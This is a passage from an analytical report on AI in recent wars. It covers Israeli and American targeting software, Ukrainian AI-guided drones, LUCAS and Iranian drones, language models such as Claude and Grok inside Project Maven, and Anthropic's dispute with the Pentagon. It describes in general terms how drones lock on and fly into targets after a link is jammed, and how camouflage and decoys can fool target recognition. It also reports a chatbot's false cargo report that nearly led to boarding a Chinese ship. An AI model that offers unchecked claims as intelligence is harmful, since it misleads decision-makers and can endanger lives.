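Israel may not have needed to adapt some of its tools for Iran. In July 2023, three months before the Gaza war, Bloomberg described Fire Factory, an Israeli program that calculates how much ammunition a set of approved targets requires, assigns the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. The article presented such tools as preparation for a confrontation with Iran and its allies. Israel may therefore have built part of its system with Iran in mind and used it in Gaza first. It is not publicly known whether Fire Factory scheduled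 the 2026 strikes, but the program relies on information about aircraft, fuel and bombs, which Israel would have in a war with either Iran or Hamas.

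## AI-guided drones in Ukraine and Iran

Militaries use Maven and the Gospel before they launch a weapon. In Ukraine, AI also steers some weapons after launch, so that war has a good claim to be the first AI war by the test of delegation. Much of the evidence comes from Ukraine's defence ministry and from people who make or fly the drones, and some of it describes events after the Iran war began.

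### Delta and the video from the front

Delta, Ukraine's own shared battlefield map, does much the same job as Maven. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025) describes one module, Vezha, that streams drone video to command centres, and another that headquarters use to assign zones and flight paths to drone crews. Detection software called Avengers searches the video. If it marks a tank, for example, staff can check the picture and pass the location to a nearby crew. American staff also sent Ukraine locations from Maven.

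The best-known official figure, more than 50,000 video streams a month, is from 2025. By August 2026 the number had doubled to over 100,000, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry doesn't say how long a stream lasts, so the total can't be converted into hours of video. It says the software detects 70 per cent of enemy targets but gives no rate of false alarms. Developers trained the software on 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta itself. That should spare them the retraining that Maven needed in Ukraine in 2022.

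In 2024, well before the Iran war, Delta's Avengers software could detect 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, according to NCIA, NATO's communications agency. That is about 1,700 a day, five times the average number of targets that American forces struck daily in Iran. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Avengers figure counts detections rather than strikes and may include the same tank detected in several videos. The ministry now says that Delta records more than 6,600 targets hit every day. Many of these may be single vehicles or soldiers, whereas an American target could be a whole base. It is also unclear how many of the targets recorded in Delta were first found by AI.

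*AI, drones and destruction* (Çelik, 2026) describes AI in Ukraine as a "decision-support element" and not the decision-maker. That description fits Delta, but the drones are harder to classify.

### How a drone finishes an attack alone

The usual short-range attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter carrying explosives, flown by a pilot wearing video goggles. Jammers can drown out the radio link, and they are often placed beside valuable targets, so pilots tend to lose control just before impact. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said in 2024 that hit rates had fallen, mainly because of jamming, to between 30 and 50 per cent for most units and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots.

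Terminal guidance is a way around this. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes Underdog, a terminal guidance module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other firms' drones. The pilot flies normally until the target is in view, places a cursor over it, checks a close-up in a small window, and selects "pixel lock". The software then follows the target from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. If the radio link fails, the drone keeps going, because it needs only its own camera and computer.

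Software can follow an object in this way without identifying it. During a test flight, the pilot turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, and the cursor briefly showed that the software could lock on to him. In this mode, the pilot is responsible for telling a Russian truck from an ambulance or his own vehicle.

The Times also describes an attack on a warehouse that Ukrainian soldiers believed a Russian drone team was using. Jamming had stopped two ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, an AI-equipped drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He and his navigator compared the video with a map, agreed on the building, and released the drone. It lost contact on the way down but still hit the warehouse wall. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any Russians.

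Early Underdog modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres to its target, and by summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 400 metres in 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72 seconds. In 72 seconds, a civilian car can drive up beside the target, and if jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't see the car or call off the attack.

AI guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to mid-range ones in 2026, according to Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*. The best-known mid-range model is the American Hornet, made by the same Schmidt company as the Bumblebee. Okunev spent several days with a Hornet crew for *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*. When the operator spots a military vehicle in the video, they give a "confirm" command and place the cursor over it.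 The drone then locks on and flies itself into the vehicle.

### What can go wrong

The software can lose the target or drift to a similar object nearby. NORDA's test was easy in this respect, because the drone chased a single car across open fields in daylight, with no power lines, trees or other traffic. Bohdan, a Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with a vehicle on uneven ground. Okunev's account from July 2026 is more favourable. He says the Hornet stays locked on even when a driver swerves. The software may have improved, or his hosts may have been keen to praise their drone.

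Software that recognises targets by type has a different weakness, because the enemy can change how things look. Russian crews have painted trucks with black and white stripes to confuse it. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports the ministry's claim that its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but gives no error rate. The Hornet crew told Okunev that they welcomed the stripes, which makes sense if a person places the cursor, because people can easily see a striped truck. A drone searching on its own might be easier to fool.

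### How often the drones hit

The most quoted hit rates come from a March 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Units could then often hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. A New York Times investigation put the Bumblebee's rate at over 70 per cent, according to DroneXL (2026).

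These numbers are plausible, but the size of the gain depends on the starting point. Going from 15 per cent to 75 is a fivefold improvement, whereas a unit that already hit 40 per cent of its targets would not quite double its rate. The hit rate also depends on whether it counts every drone launched or only those that get near a target. If a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 on the way and hits with 75 per cent of the rest, it scores 45 hits, which is still good but less than half the number launched.

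Technicians told the Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This could be consistent with Bondar's figures, because a skilled pilot may well be more accurate than the software when the signal is clear but will usually miss without a signal.

Most of the 2026 evidence is about quantity. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, a defence source told Rozouvan in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. This figure counts drones used, not hits. Analysts identified 130 mid-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. The two figures can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because they cover different months and the analysts presumably missed strikes that left no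 public footage. Okunev reports that one unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. Its deputy drone commander attributed this not only to the Hornet but also to better tactics, more experienced crews and closer work with intelligence.

### How far this is from an autonomous weapon

A person selects the target of a drone on pixel lock, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon. The same is true of the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile from the 1990s. The soldier locks the missile's infrared camera onto a tank, fires, and can take cover while the missile steers itself. Ukrainian engineers have put a similar ability into far cheaper weapons that fly much farther.

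According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons*, Ukrainian units use more than 70 AI systems to strike targets, and as a general rule a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging each target. But the ministry's page on training data also describes a common scenario in which a drone enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". A drone that attacks under that logic is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

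The same question applies to mid-range drones. The ministry says their onboard systems take over when a drone reaches its assigned area, automatically mark a valid target, and guide the final dive. Okunev saw an operator confirm the target, but an operator can do that only while the link to the drone works. The ministry doesn't say whether the drone gives up the attack or the software chooses a target if jamming cuts the link before the drone has found one.

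There is one report of drones killing people they had selected themselves. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed to New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and that two Russian soldiers died. This was a one-off test in about mid-2024, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The manufacturer benefits from appearing to have capable drones, so its claim needs support from another source, such as the military unit involved.

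Other sources suggest that such attacks were not routine. In 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically don't find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. At the end of that year, the Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission, though it reported that some could identify targets on their own at the end of a flight. In October 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was still warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions "as soon as next year", according to Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

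### The American LUCAS drone

The United States first used its Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS) drone in combat on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. The Arizona company SpektreWorks copied it from the Iranian Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies long distances and explodes on impact. DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones ‘remain ready’* gives a price of $10,000 to $55,000 each and reports that Central Command declined to say how many it had used.

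Defense News (2026) called LUCAS an "autonomous kamikaze drone", and DroneXL (2026) credited it with "autonomous AI flight controls and swarm coordination". Central Command's announcement, as The Jerusalem Post quoted it, mentioned the drone's low cost and the Iranian drone it was modeled on, but not AI. "Autonomous" may mean only that no pilot steers the drone. The basic Shahed-136 flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. A copy that did the same would navigate autonomously, but people would choose every target.

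This would have been enough for many targets in Iran. Brett Velicovich, a former American intelligence soldier who founded a drone company, told DefenseScoop that LUCAS had probably hit strategic sites such as drone factories. A drone can hit a factory without recognising it, because a factory doesn't move. LUCAS may be able to do more, but there is no documented case of one choosing a target or coordinating with others over Iran. CNN's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that American forces used one-way drones again in July, this time with attack boats.

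### Iran's drones

Physical evidence of AI in an Iranian-designed drone comes from Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukrainian air defences brought down a Shahed that Russia had launched at the Sumy region. Specialists found an Nvidia computer module and a thermal camera inside, which would allow the drone to identify a target and steer towards it without satellite navigation. Recorded Future found no public evidence that Iran used this variant in 2026. Between 28 February and 1 June, no published examination of Iranian wreckage identified AI components.

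That is only moderate evidence that there were none. The United Arab Emirates said in early March that it alone had stopped hundreds of Iranian drones, and it didn't mention any AI-equipped ones. But governments rarely publish everything they find in wreckage, and a drone that hits its target may leave little to examine.

Russia may have supplied Iran with some AI-guided drones. Unconfirmed photographs from near Dubai's Jebel Ali port showed wreckage with Russian factory markings, and a US defence official said Russia might be sending drones that use AI to fly without a signal. Recorded Future considers such transfers plausible but has not confirmed that Iran used AI-guided drones in battle.

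The evidence for Iran's own claims is even weaker. Iran advertised AI navigation in its Arash-2 drone and said the drone had struck Israel's Ben Gurion Airport on 21 March, but neither Israeli nor American sources have confirmed the strike or the AI. The Arash-2 reportedly also homes in on radio emissions. If so, it could find a radar by itself, but it would not need machine learning to do this, just as the Harpy does not. Iran's explosive boats behaved like weapons that people steer remotely or program in advance.

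### Which war delegated more

On the public evidence, Ukraine gave machines more of the final attack decision, and did so before the Iran war. By spring 2025 Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions, according to their manufacturer, and by the end of that year NORDA had delivered over 50,000 Underdog modules. Pilots can choose whether to use pixel lock, so the number of attacks they completed with it is unknown. For Iran, the public record contains only general descriptions of LUCAS and unconfirmed claims about Iranian drones.

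Ukrainian pilots certainly handed over the last stretch of the flight and, once the link failed, could no longer call off the attack. The evidence that they also handed over the choice of target is mainly one manufacturer's account of a test and some ambiguous ministry descriptions. If the ministry's area-search mode does attack without confirmation, Ukraine easily passes the delegation test. Otherwise, it still has a lead over Iran, but a narrower one, because a guided missile also finishes its flight without human control.

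Two months before the Iran war began, the Times reported that even in Ukraine, drones under full human control far outnumbered AI-guided ones and caused most battlefield wounds. The war in Ukraine was not yet an AI war either, by the standard that made it the first drone war.

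## Whether language models made this war different

Pilots in Ukraine were using AI-guided drones before the Iran war, and American forces had been using Maven's object detection for eight years. The newest part of the American system in 2026 was a language model, Claude, which Anthropic built for general use. Olson points out in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) that the same model can draft a marketing email or suggest a quick dinner.

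The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* reported in March, citing two unnamed people, that this was Claude's first use in "major war operations". George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) repeated the claim as fact on 5 March, so other reports of it may rest on the same two people. The qualifier "major" is needed because the Post also reported that American forces had used Claude against terror plots and in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro.

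### What a language model adds to Maven

Developers trained Maven's object detectors to find particular things in pictures, and had to retrain them when those things were in snow. A language model works mainly on text and does not need retraining for each new question. Much of a headquarters' information is text, such as intercepted conversations, agents' reports, old target files and the previous night's orders.

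Albergotti reports that Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents for Maven, so an officer might start the day with one page instead of sixty reports. A language model can also answer an ordinary question across several databases by turning it into the right search for each one, though the databases may have different search forms and different names for the same things. It can also draft a target file or a set of options for a commander to compare.

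The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Olson, adds "simulating battle scenarios" to the list. This could mean that Claude wrote a few paragraphs about how Iran might react to losing a port, or that it set up runs of a separate program that calculates flight times and fuel. Claude's written predictions would be much less reliable than the program's calculations.

Asking a question in plain English also takes less training than writing a database query, so more people can use the system. More than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven by May 2025, according to the Post. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy aimed to put leading AI models "directly in the hands of" the department's three million civilian and military personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

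### From a question to a target file

Suppose an officer asks which coastal air defence batteries have moved since Tuesday and where they are now. Maven's exact method is not public, but systems of this kind generally work the same way.

The model first turns the question into searches. "Coastal" might mean within 10 kilometres of the sea or within 50. "Since Tuesday" might refer to when a battery moved or when someone reported it, and a report filed on Wednesday may describe a move on Sunday. If the search uses the wrong date, the officer gets an accurate answer to a slightly different question, and probably won't notice.

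The software then runs the searches and returns, say, 40 passages. It may miss a report that uses a different spelling of a Persian place name, or one in a database it isn't connected to.

Next, the model writes an answer based on the passages. It might give one battery the coordinates of another with a similar name, or shorten "possibly relocated" to "relocated". It might also add a location that appears in none of the passages. A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, and a sentence about a battery that has moved is likely to include its new location.

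When object-detection software mistakenly draws a box around a rock, an analyst can see the error in the picture. A language model's false sentence about a battery looks just like a true one, and it usually comes without the confidence score that an object detector gives. Designers can link each statement to its source, but this helps only if the officer opens the link and checks that the passage supports the statement.

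Finally, the officer asks for a target file. The wrong location appears in a standard form, next to a correct description of the battery and a sensible reason for attacking it. The reviewer sees the form but not the 40 passages. If someone saves the file to a database, a later search may return it as a source, and the mistake will seem to be confirmed by a second report.

Even a very accurate model would make such mistakes fairly often. If each answer contains 20 statements, and each statement independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, about 18 per cent of answers will contain at least one error. An officer who has checked ten answers in a row and found no errors may well stop checking.

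There is some evidence that people do stop checking. A separate Defense One article (2026) cites Wharton researchers who found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and sometimes relied on results they knew were wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Targeting staff have procedures and training that most users lack, but they also work tired and in a hurry.

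Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI ethics, calls speed a cover for "indiscriminate targeting", given "how inaccurate these models are". No error rate for Claude within Maven is public, so it is hard to say whether her criticism applies to the system that American forces used in Iran.

### The Chinese ship

One such error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

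The report was false. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had put intelligence related to the ship's manifest into an AI chatbot. The chatbot reportedly drew on public information and classified signals intelligence, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up this answer in the military's usual format for intelligence reports. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

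CNN relied on four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its requests for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Schuler doesn't name the chatbot, and nothing in the account connects it with Maven, so the episode is not evidence about the software that helped choose targets in Iran.

The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. A colleague who saw the answer on the analyst's screen could have recognized it as a chatbot's and might have asked where the information came from. In the familiar format of an intelligence report, it apparently looked like conventional work. Human analysts have also misread cargo manifests, and people caught this error before anyone boarded, though late. CNN found that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

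### What Claude did in Iran

News organisations disagree about whether Claude helped choose targets. The Post gives the most detailed account that it did. It reports that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested and ranked targets during the planning, and two people familiar with the system said it suggested hundreds. The Journal lists "target identification" among Claude's uses. Lyngaas's CNN article, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites multiple sources familiar with American operations who said that tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders.

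Albergotti, who draws on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, gives Claude a smaller role. In his account, Maven suggests the targets and Claude summarises documents for it. He wrote in March that language models were far from being able to make targeting decisions.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on that Maven does not need, on the grounds that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model and that Palantir's platform already offered other AI models before Claude reached classified networks. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it also says that Claude doesn't directly recommend targets but helps Maven's other modules work together. The New York Times likewise reported that Claude does not directly create targets.

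These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Post's sources were describing Maven and Claude together, and Maven could suggest targets before it had a language model. Their statements would be true even if Claude had only written the explanations for Maven's list of targets.

Summarising is also hard to separate from suggesting. Suppose Claude reduces 500 intelligence reports to ten lines, one of which mentions a missile launcher in a quarry. Claude has only summarised, but an officer who reads the summary learns about that launcher and not about whatever was left out. Officials could therefore honestly describe the same use of Claude as flagging targets or as recommending none.

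Defense One's reasons show that Maven could work without Claude, but they do not show what Claude did in March. Records of the officers' questions and the answers they received would show much of what it did, but the Pentagon has not released any.

"Hundreds" is also a fairly small number for this campaign. If Claude and Maven suggested fewer than 1,000 targets before the war and American forces struck all of them, that would be less than 8 per cent of the 13,000 targets they struck. But the Post's figure covers only the planning, and the system may have suggested many more once the fighting began.

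### Grok

Maven used at least one language model besides Claude. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story of 17 June, reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn statement that Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI, was already in use within Project Maven. The US Justice Department submitted the statement in a lawsuit in which the civil rights organisation NAACP accused xAI of running gas turbines without permits to power a large data centre. The department filed a brief defending the turbines on 15 June.

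Stanley also said that Maven had enabled American forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok made possible. A press summary quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre credits Grok with enabling those strikes, but AFP's version, which credits Maven, makes a much weaker claim about Grok.

Even with the weaker claim, the timing is unclear. American forces struck over 1,000 targets on the first day and averaged about 340 a day over the campaign, so the 96 hours were most likely the opening four days. Claude was in Maven then. AFP writes that the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors after ending its contracts with the company in late February. If Grok joined Maven only after that, it can have contributed little to the opening strikes. It is also unclear from the statements AFP quotes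 which tasks Grok performed.

Stanley made his statement under oath, so it is good evidence that Grok was in Maven by June. It is weaker evidence of Grok's importance, because the government was trying to persuade a court that shutting down the turbines would harm national security. According to Gizmodo, the same filing called Grok one of only four leading proprietary models that could support the Pentagon's work. The government meant this to show that such models were scarce, but it also means the Pentagon had three alternatives to Grok.

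### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials called Claude's part in the Maduro raid one of the flashpoints in the dispute. Another was an answer that an official attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though the company called that account "patently false".

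On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that American forces used Claude in attacking Iran within hours of the order. One of the Post's sources said commanders had become so dependent on the system that, if Amodei told the military to stop using it, the government would use its powers to keep the system until a replacement was found.

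This dependence doesn't prove that the campaign needed Claude, since no headquarters would willingly replace even its email system just before an attack. According to officials, commanders approved the strikes and the targets were abroad, so Anthropic's two conditions wouldn't have prevented this use of Claude. The argument over those conditions was mostly about who would set the limits in future.

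The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. It made two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

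The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that it was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. The majority held that the department had enough grounds to conclude that integrating Claude further into its systems was a national security risk covered by the law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal powers. Anthropic said it disagreed with the appeals court and was considering further review.

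Suppliers had objected to military uses of their technology before 2026. Google left Maven, and in 2023 SpaceX said it had acted to stop Ukraine from using its Starlink satellite service to control drones. Unlike Google, Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the military, but on its own terms.

Other suppliers may have accepted fewer conditions. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complains that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies on 1 May, including SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, but released almost no details of the contracts. Outsiders therefore can't tell what limits, if any, apply to the models that replace Claude.

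### Earlier uses in Venezuela and Gaza

American forces used Claude in the Maduro raid almost two months before the Iran war, so the war was not the first military operation in which they used it. It could still be the first major war in which they did, since the raid aimed to seize one man. Little is publicly known about what Claude did in Venezuela, so it is hard to say whether it did new tasks in the Iran war or only more of the same ones.

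The war in Gaza is stronger evidence against the broader claim that no military had used a commercial language model in a major war before Iran. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of AI models from OpenAI and Microsoft had risen steeply after October 2023. It also reported that the military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which staff could then check against Israel's own targeting systems. The narrower claim that still holds is that Iran was the first major war in which American forces used a general-purpose language model inside their main targeting platform.

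That is a first, but a new component does not necessarily make a new kind of war. Drones changed the war in Ukraine for soldiers at the front, because drones cause most of their wounds. In Iran, aircraft and missiles struck targets that people had approved, and an Iranian radar crew could not have known whether a language model or an officer had drafted the file on their radar. The difference would be larger if language models greatly increased the number of files, as the claimed rise to 5,000 targets a day would imply (also reported by GZERO Media, 2026).

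The better argument that language models made this war different is that one product can help with many different jobs. A detector trained on trucks can be wrong only about things that look like trucks. The military can use a general-purpose chatbot for a target list, a supply table or a ship's manifest, and the chatbot can be wrong about any of them. The false report about the Chinese ship came from a single analyst with a question about cargo.

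## Whether AI explains the pace and results of the strikes

If AI made a large difference to the campaign, it should show up in the number of targets American forces struck each day. CSIS says that the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day were ten times what had been possible before the Maven Smart System. But in 2003, 14 years before Project Maven began, American-led forces bombed Iraq at what looks like a faster pace and kept it up for a month.

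### How the pace rose and fell

The United States struck over 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day, but the daily pace varied a lot. It struck over 1,000 on the first day. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* quotes Adm. Cooper as saying the total was "nearly 2,000" when the operation was almost 100 hours old, which implies a little over 300 a day after the first. US Central Command's (CENTCOM's) *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets after 13 days, so the pace must have risen again to about 450 a day. CENTCOM later reported over 11,000 after 29 days and over 13,000 after 38, which implies roughly 310 a day and then 220.

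CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains most of these changes without mentioning AI. On the first day, American forces worked from a target list that Central Command had kept for years. They then slowed down, probably to save long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. The pace picked up between the seventh and tenth days because Iran's air defences were weak enough for aircraft to fly over much of the country and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each. It then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and staff were probably using up the original list faster than they could add to it.

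Targeting software could solve only the shortage of new targets. Maven presumably worked about as fast on the second day as on the first, but the number of targets struck fell by about two-thirds.

### Comparing Iran with earlier wars

Militaries count strikes in different units. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. An aim point is the exact spot a weapon is meant to hit, and a large factory might have ten. A target may be the whole factory or, in some counts, each building. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) warns that there is no agreed ratio between targets, strikes and munitions.

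The sortie count for Iraq in 1991 comes from *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a study by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The main source for 2003 is the air commander's own tally, Moseley's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). The tally covers 19 March to 18 April, according to Dudney's *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers* (2003). Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force tallies results of coalition air war* gives the number of aim points. The opening-day figure for 2003 comes from the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003). Airwars took the figures for Gaza, Lebanon and the campaign against Islamic State from military statements.

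| Campaign | Opening day | Daily average | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 1991 | 150 targets | about 930 air-to-ground sorties | 43 days |
| Iraq 2003 | nearly 1,000 strike sorties (21 March) | about 810 aim points | 31 days |
| Islamic State, from 2014 | no figure | about 16 targets | six months |
| Gaza 2023 | no figure | about 480 targets | 23 days |
| Lebanon 2024 | 1,600 targets | about 200 targets | two months |
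| Iran 2026, United States | over 1,000 targets | about 340 targets | 38 days |
| Iran 2026, Israel | 500 to 750 targets | about 100 targets | about 40 days |

The average number of targets Israel struck per day in Gaza depends on when the count starts. Israel announced on 1 November that it had struck 11,000 targets. Airwars treats this as 23 days of bombing, which gives about 480 a day, but counting from 7 October gives about 430. Another figure for Gaza, 15,000 targets in 35 days, also averages about 430 a day. The two totals are consistent, because reaching the larger one would have meant striking about 4,000 more targets in roughly ten days, which is a similar rate. This makes the larger total plausible but doesn't confirm it, since the two may share a source.

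On either figure, Israel struck more targets a day in Gaza than the United States did in Iran. Israel also struck more targets on its first day in Lebanon than the United States did on its first day in Iran. Airwars found that the Iran campaign was faster than any other in recent decades, but it counted American and Israeli strikes together, at 1,000 targets a day for the first four days. The Israeli half is an estimate that assumes Israel kept striking 500 targets a day after the first day. That would mean Israel struck half of its campaign total in those four days.

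A pattern in recent air campaigns favours AI as an explanation for the pace of the strikes. According to Airwars, air forces rarely declared more than 250 targets in a day before October 2023, and the militaries that have done so since, in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran, all had AI targeting systems. Airwars concludes that such systems are probably contributing to American target lists.

Iraq in 2003 is the main exception. The 810 aim points a day there can't be compared directly with the 340 targets a day in Iran, because an aim point is usually smaller than a target. But many of the American targets in Iran were probably single buildings or vehicles, much like aim points, since Cooper reported "more than 2,000 munitions" for nearly 2,000 targets, which may be little more than one weapon each. CSIS puts the 2003 ratio at around 1.5 munitions per target. At that ratio, the 29,199 munitions used in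 the 2003 campaign correspond to about 630 targets a day, still nearly twice the average in Iran.

The same holds for precision weapons. Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) reports that 68 per cent of the munitions were guided, or about 640 a day. FlightGlobal's running totals rise from 10,000 guided munitions on 1 April 2003 to 18,000 on 7 April, or over 1,300 a day. RUSI's analysts wrote that the United States had never before in its modern history conducted precision strikes at the rate it did in Iran. They were probably wrong if they meant the campaign as a whole. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* more cautiously describes a sustained tempo "not seen since the invasion of Iraq in 2003".

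One important difference is that the 2003 campaign supported a ground invasion. Many of the bombs fell on Iraqi units that American troops were already fighting, and those targets did not need months of research. The coalition also had many more aircraft. Human Rights Watch, citing Moseley's report, gives a total of 735 fighters and 51 bombers, while Cooper spoke of 200 fighters at the start of the Iran war.

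American forces did a lot in Iran with a smaller force, but they don't seem to have hit more targets per flight than in Iraq in 2003. In that war, fighters and bombers flew 20,733 sorties against 25,240 aim points, or about 1.2 per flight. In the first 29 days over Iran, CENTCOM counted over 11,000 combat flights and over 11,000 targets, or about one per flight. This comparison is crude because some flights in 2003 were patrols and missiles from ships hit some of the Iranian targets, but a tenfold improvement in targeting would probably still show up.

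### "Nearly double" shock and awe

The air campaign against Iraq opened on 21 March 2003 with heavy bombing known as "shock and awe". Cooper said that the first 24 hours in Iran were "nearly double the scale", according to Israel National News. A few days into the war, Hegseth said that the operation had "thus far" delivered twice the air power of shock and awe, according to the White House's *America’s Warriors Are Obliterating Iranian Terror Regime with Unrelenting Force* (2026). His claim is less impressive than Cooper's because several days of bombing could easily exceed one day's.

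Neither man said what he was counting. Cooper can't have meant strike sorties, because nearly twice the 2003 figure would be almost 2,000 in a day, or about ten for each of his 200 fighters, plus whatever the bombers flew.

He may have meant weapons, in which case the claim is plausible for the United States and Israel together but doubtful for the United States alone. FlightGlobal counted more than 400 Tomahawk missiles, about 100 air-launched cruise missiles and 700 guided bombs in the opening days of the 2003 war, or about 1,200 weapons in all. American forces reported using "more than 2,000" munitions in Iran in almost 100 hours, so they are unlikely to have used 2,400, twice the 2003 total, in the first 24. But Cooper was describing strikes carried out "together with Israel", which Airwars estimates was dropping about 1,000 munitions a day. If American forces used a little over 1,000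 on the first day, the combined total was nearly double the 2003 figure.

### A capacity of 1,000 or 5,000 a day

An intelligence official told Manson that the system's capacity rose from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) describes these figures as the number of targets the system could "process". Processing a target means preparing its file. Someone still has to approve the strike and send a weapon, so the figures are not counts of strikes.

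The strikes on Iran averaged 342 targets a day, about a third of the claimed capacity before language models and 7 per cent of the claimed capacity with them. At 5,000 a day, staff could have processed all 13,000 targets in less than three days, but the strikes took 38 days. If the official's figures are right, factors other than target processing mostly limited the campaign's pace.

The starting figure of under 100 targets a day is odd, because American forces hit far more than that in 2003. It may refer to how many new targets a headquarters could find and prepare from scratch in a day. A tenfold improvement in that would be valuable, but the first day's total in Iran can't measure it, because forces were working through an old list. Yet CSIS compares the two when it calls that total a tenfold increase.

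CSIS repeats the tenfold and fivefold gains in speed from Manson's book. These look like the same estimate in another form, since ten times 100 is 1,000 and five times 1,000 is 5,000, so they shouldn't count as independent support.

### Other explanations for the pace

The best case for the limited-role view starts with the fact that about 9,000 of the 13,000 targets were not dynamic, which suggests that staff could have prepared most of them before the war. RUSI's paper on modern targeting says that striking on this scale "was only possible through the collation and cohering of decades of data points". But AI appears to have helped with some of that preparation. The same paper says that Israel "banks" targets before a war in AI-enabled databases, and Maven reportedly suggested some of the American targets during the planning.

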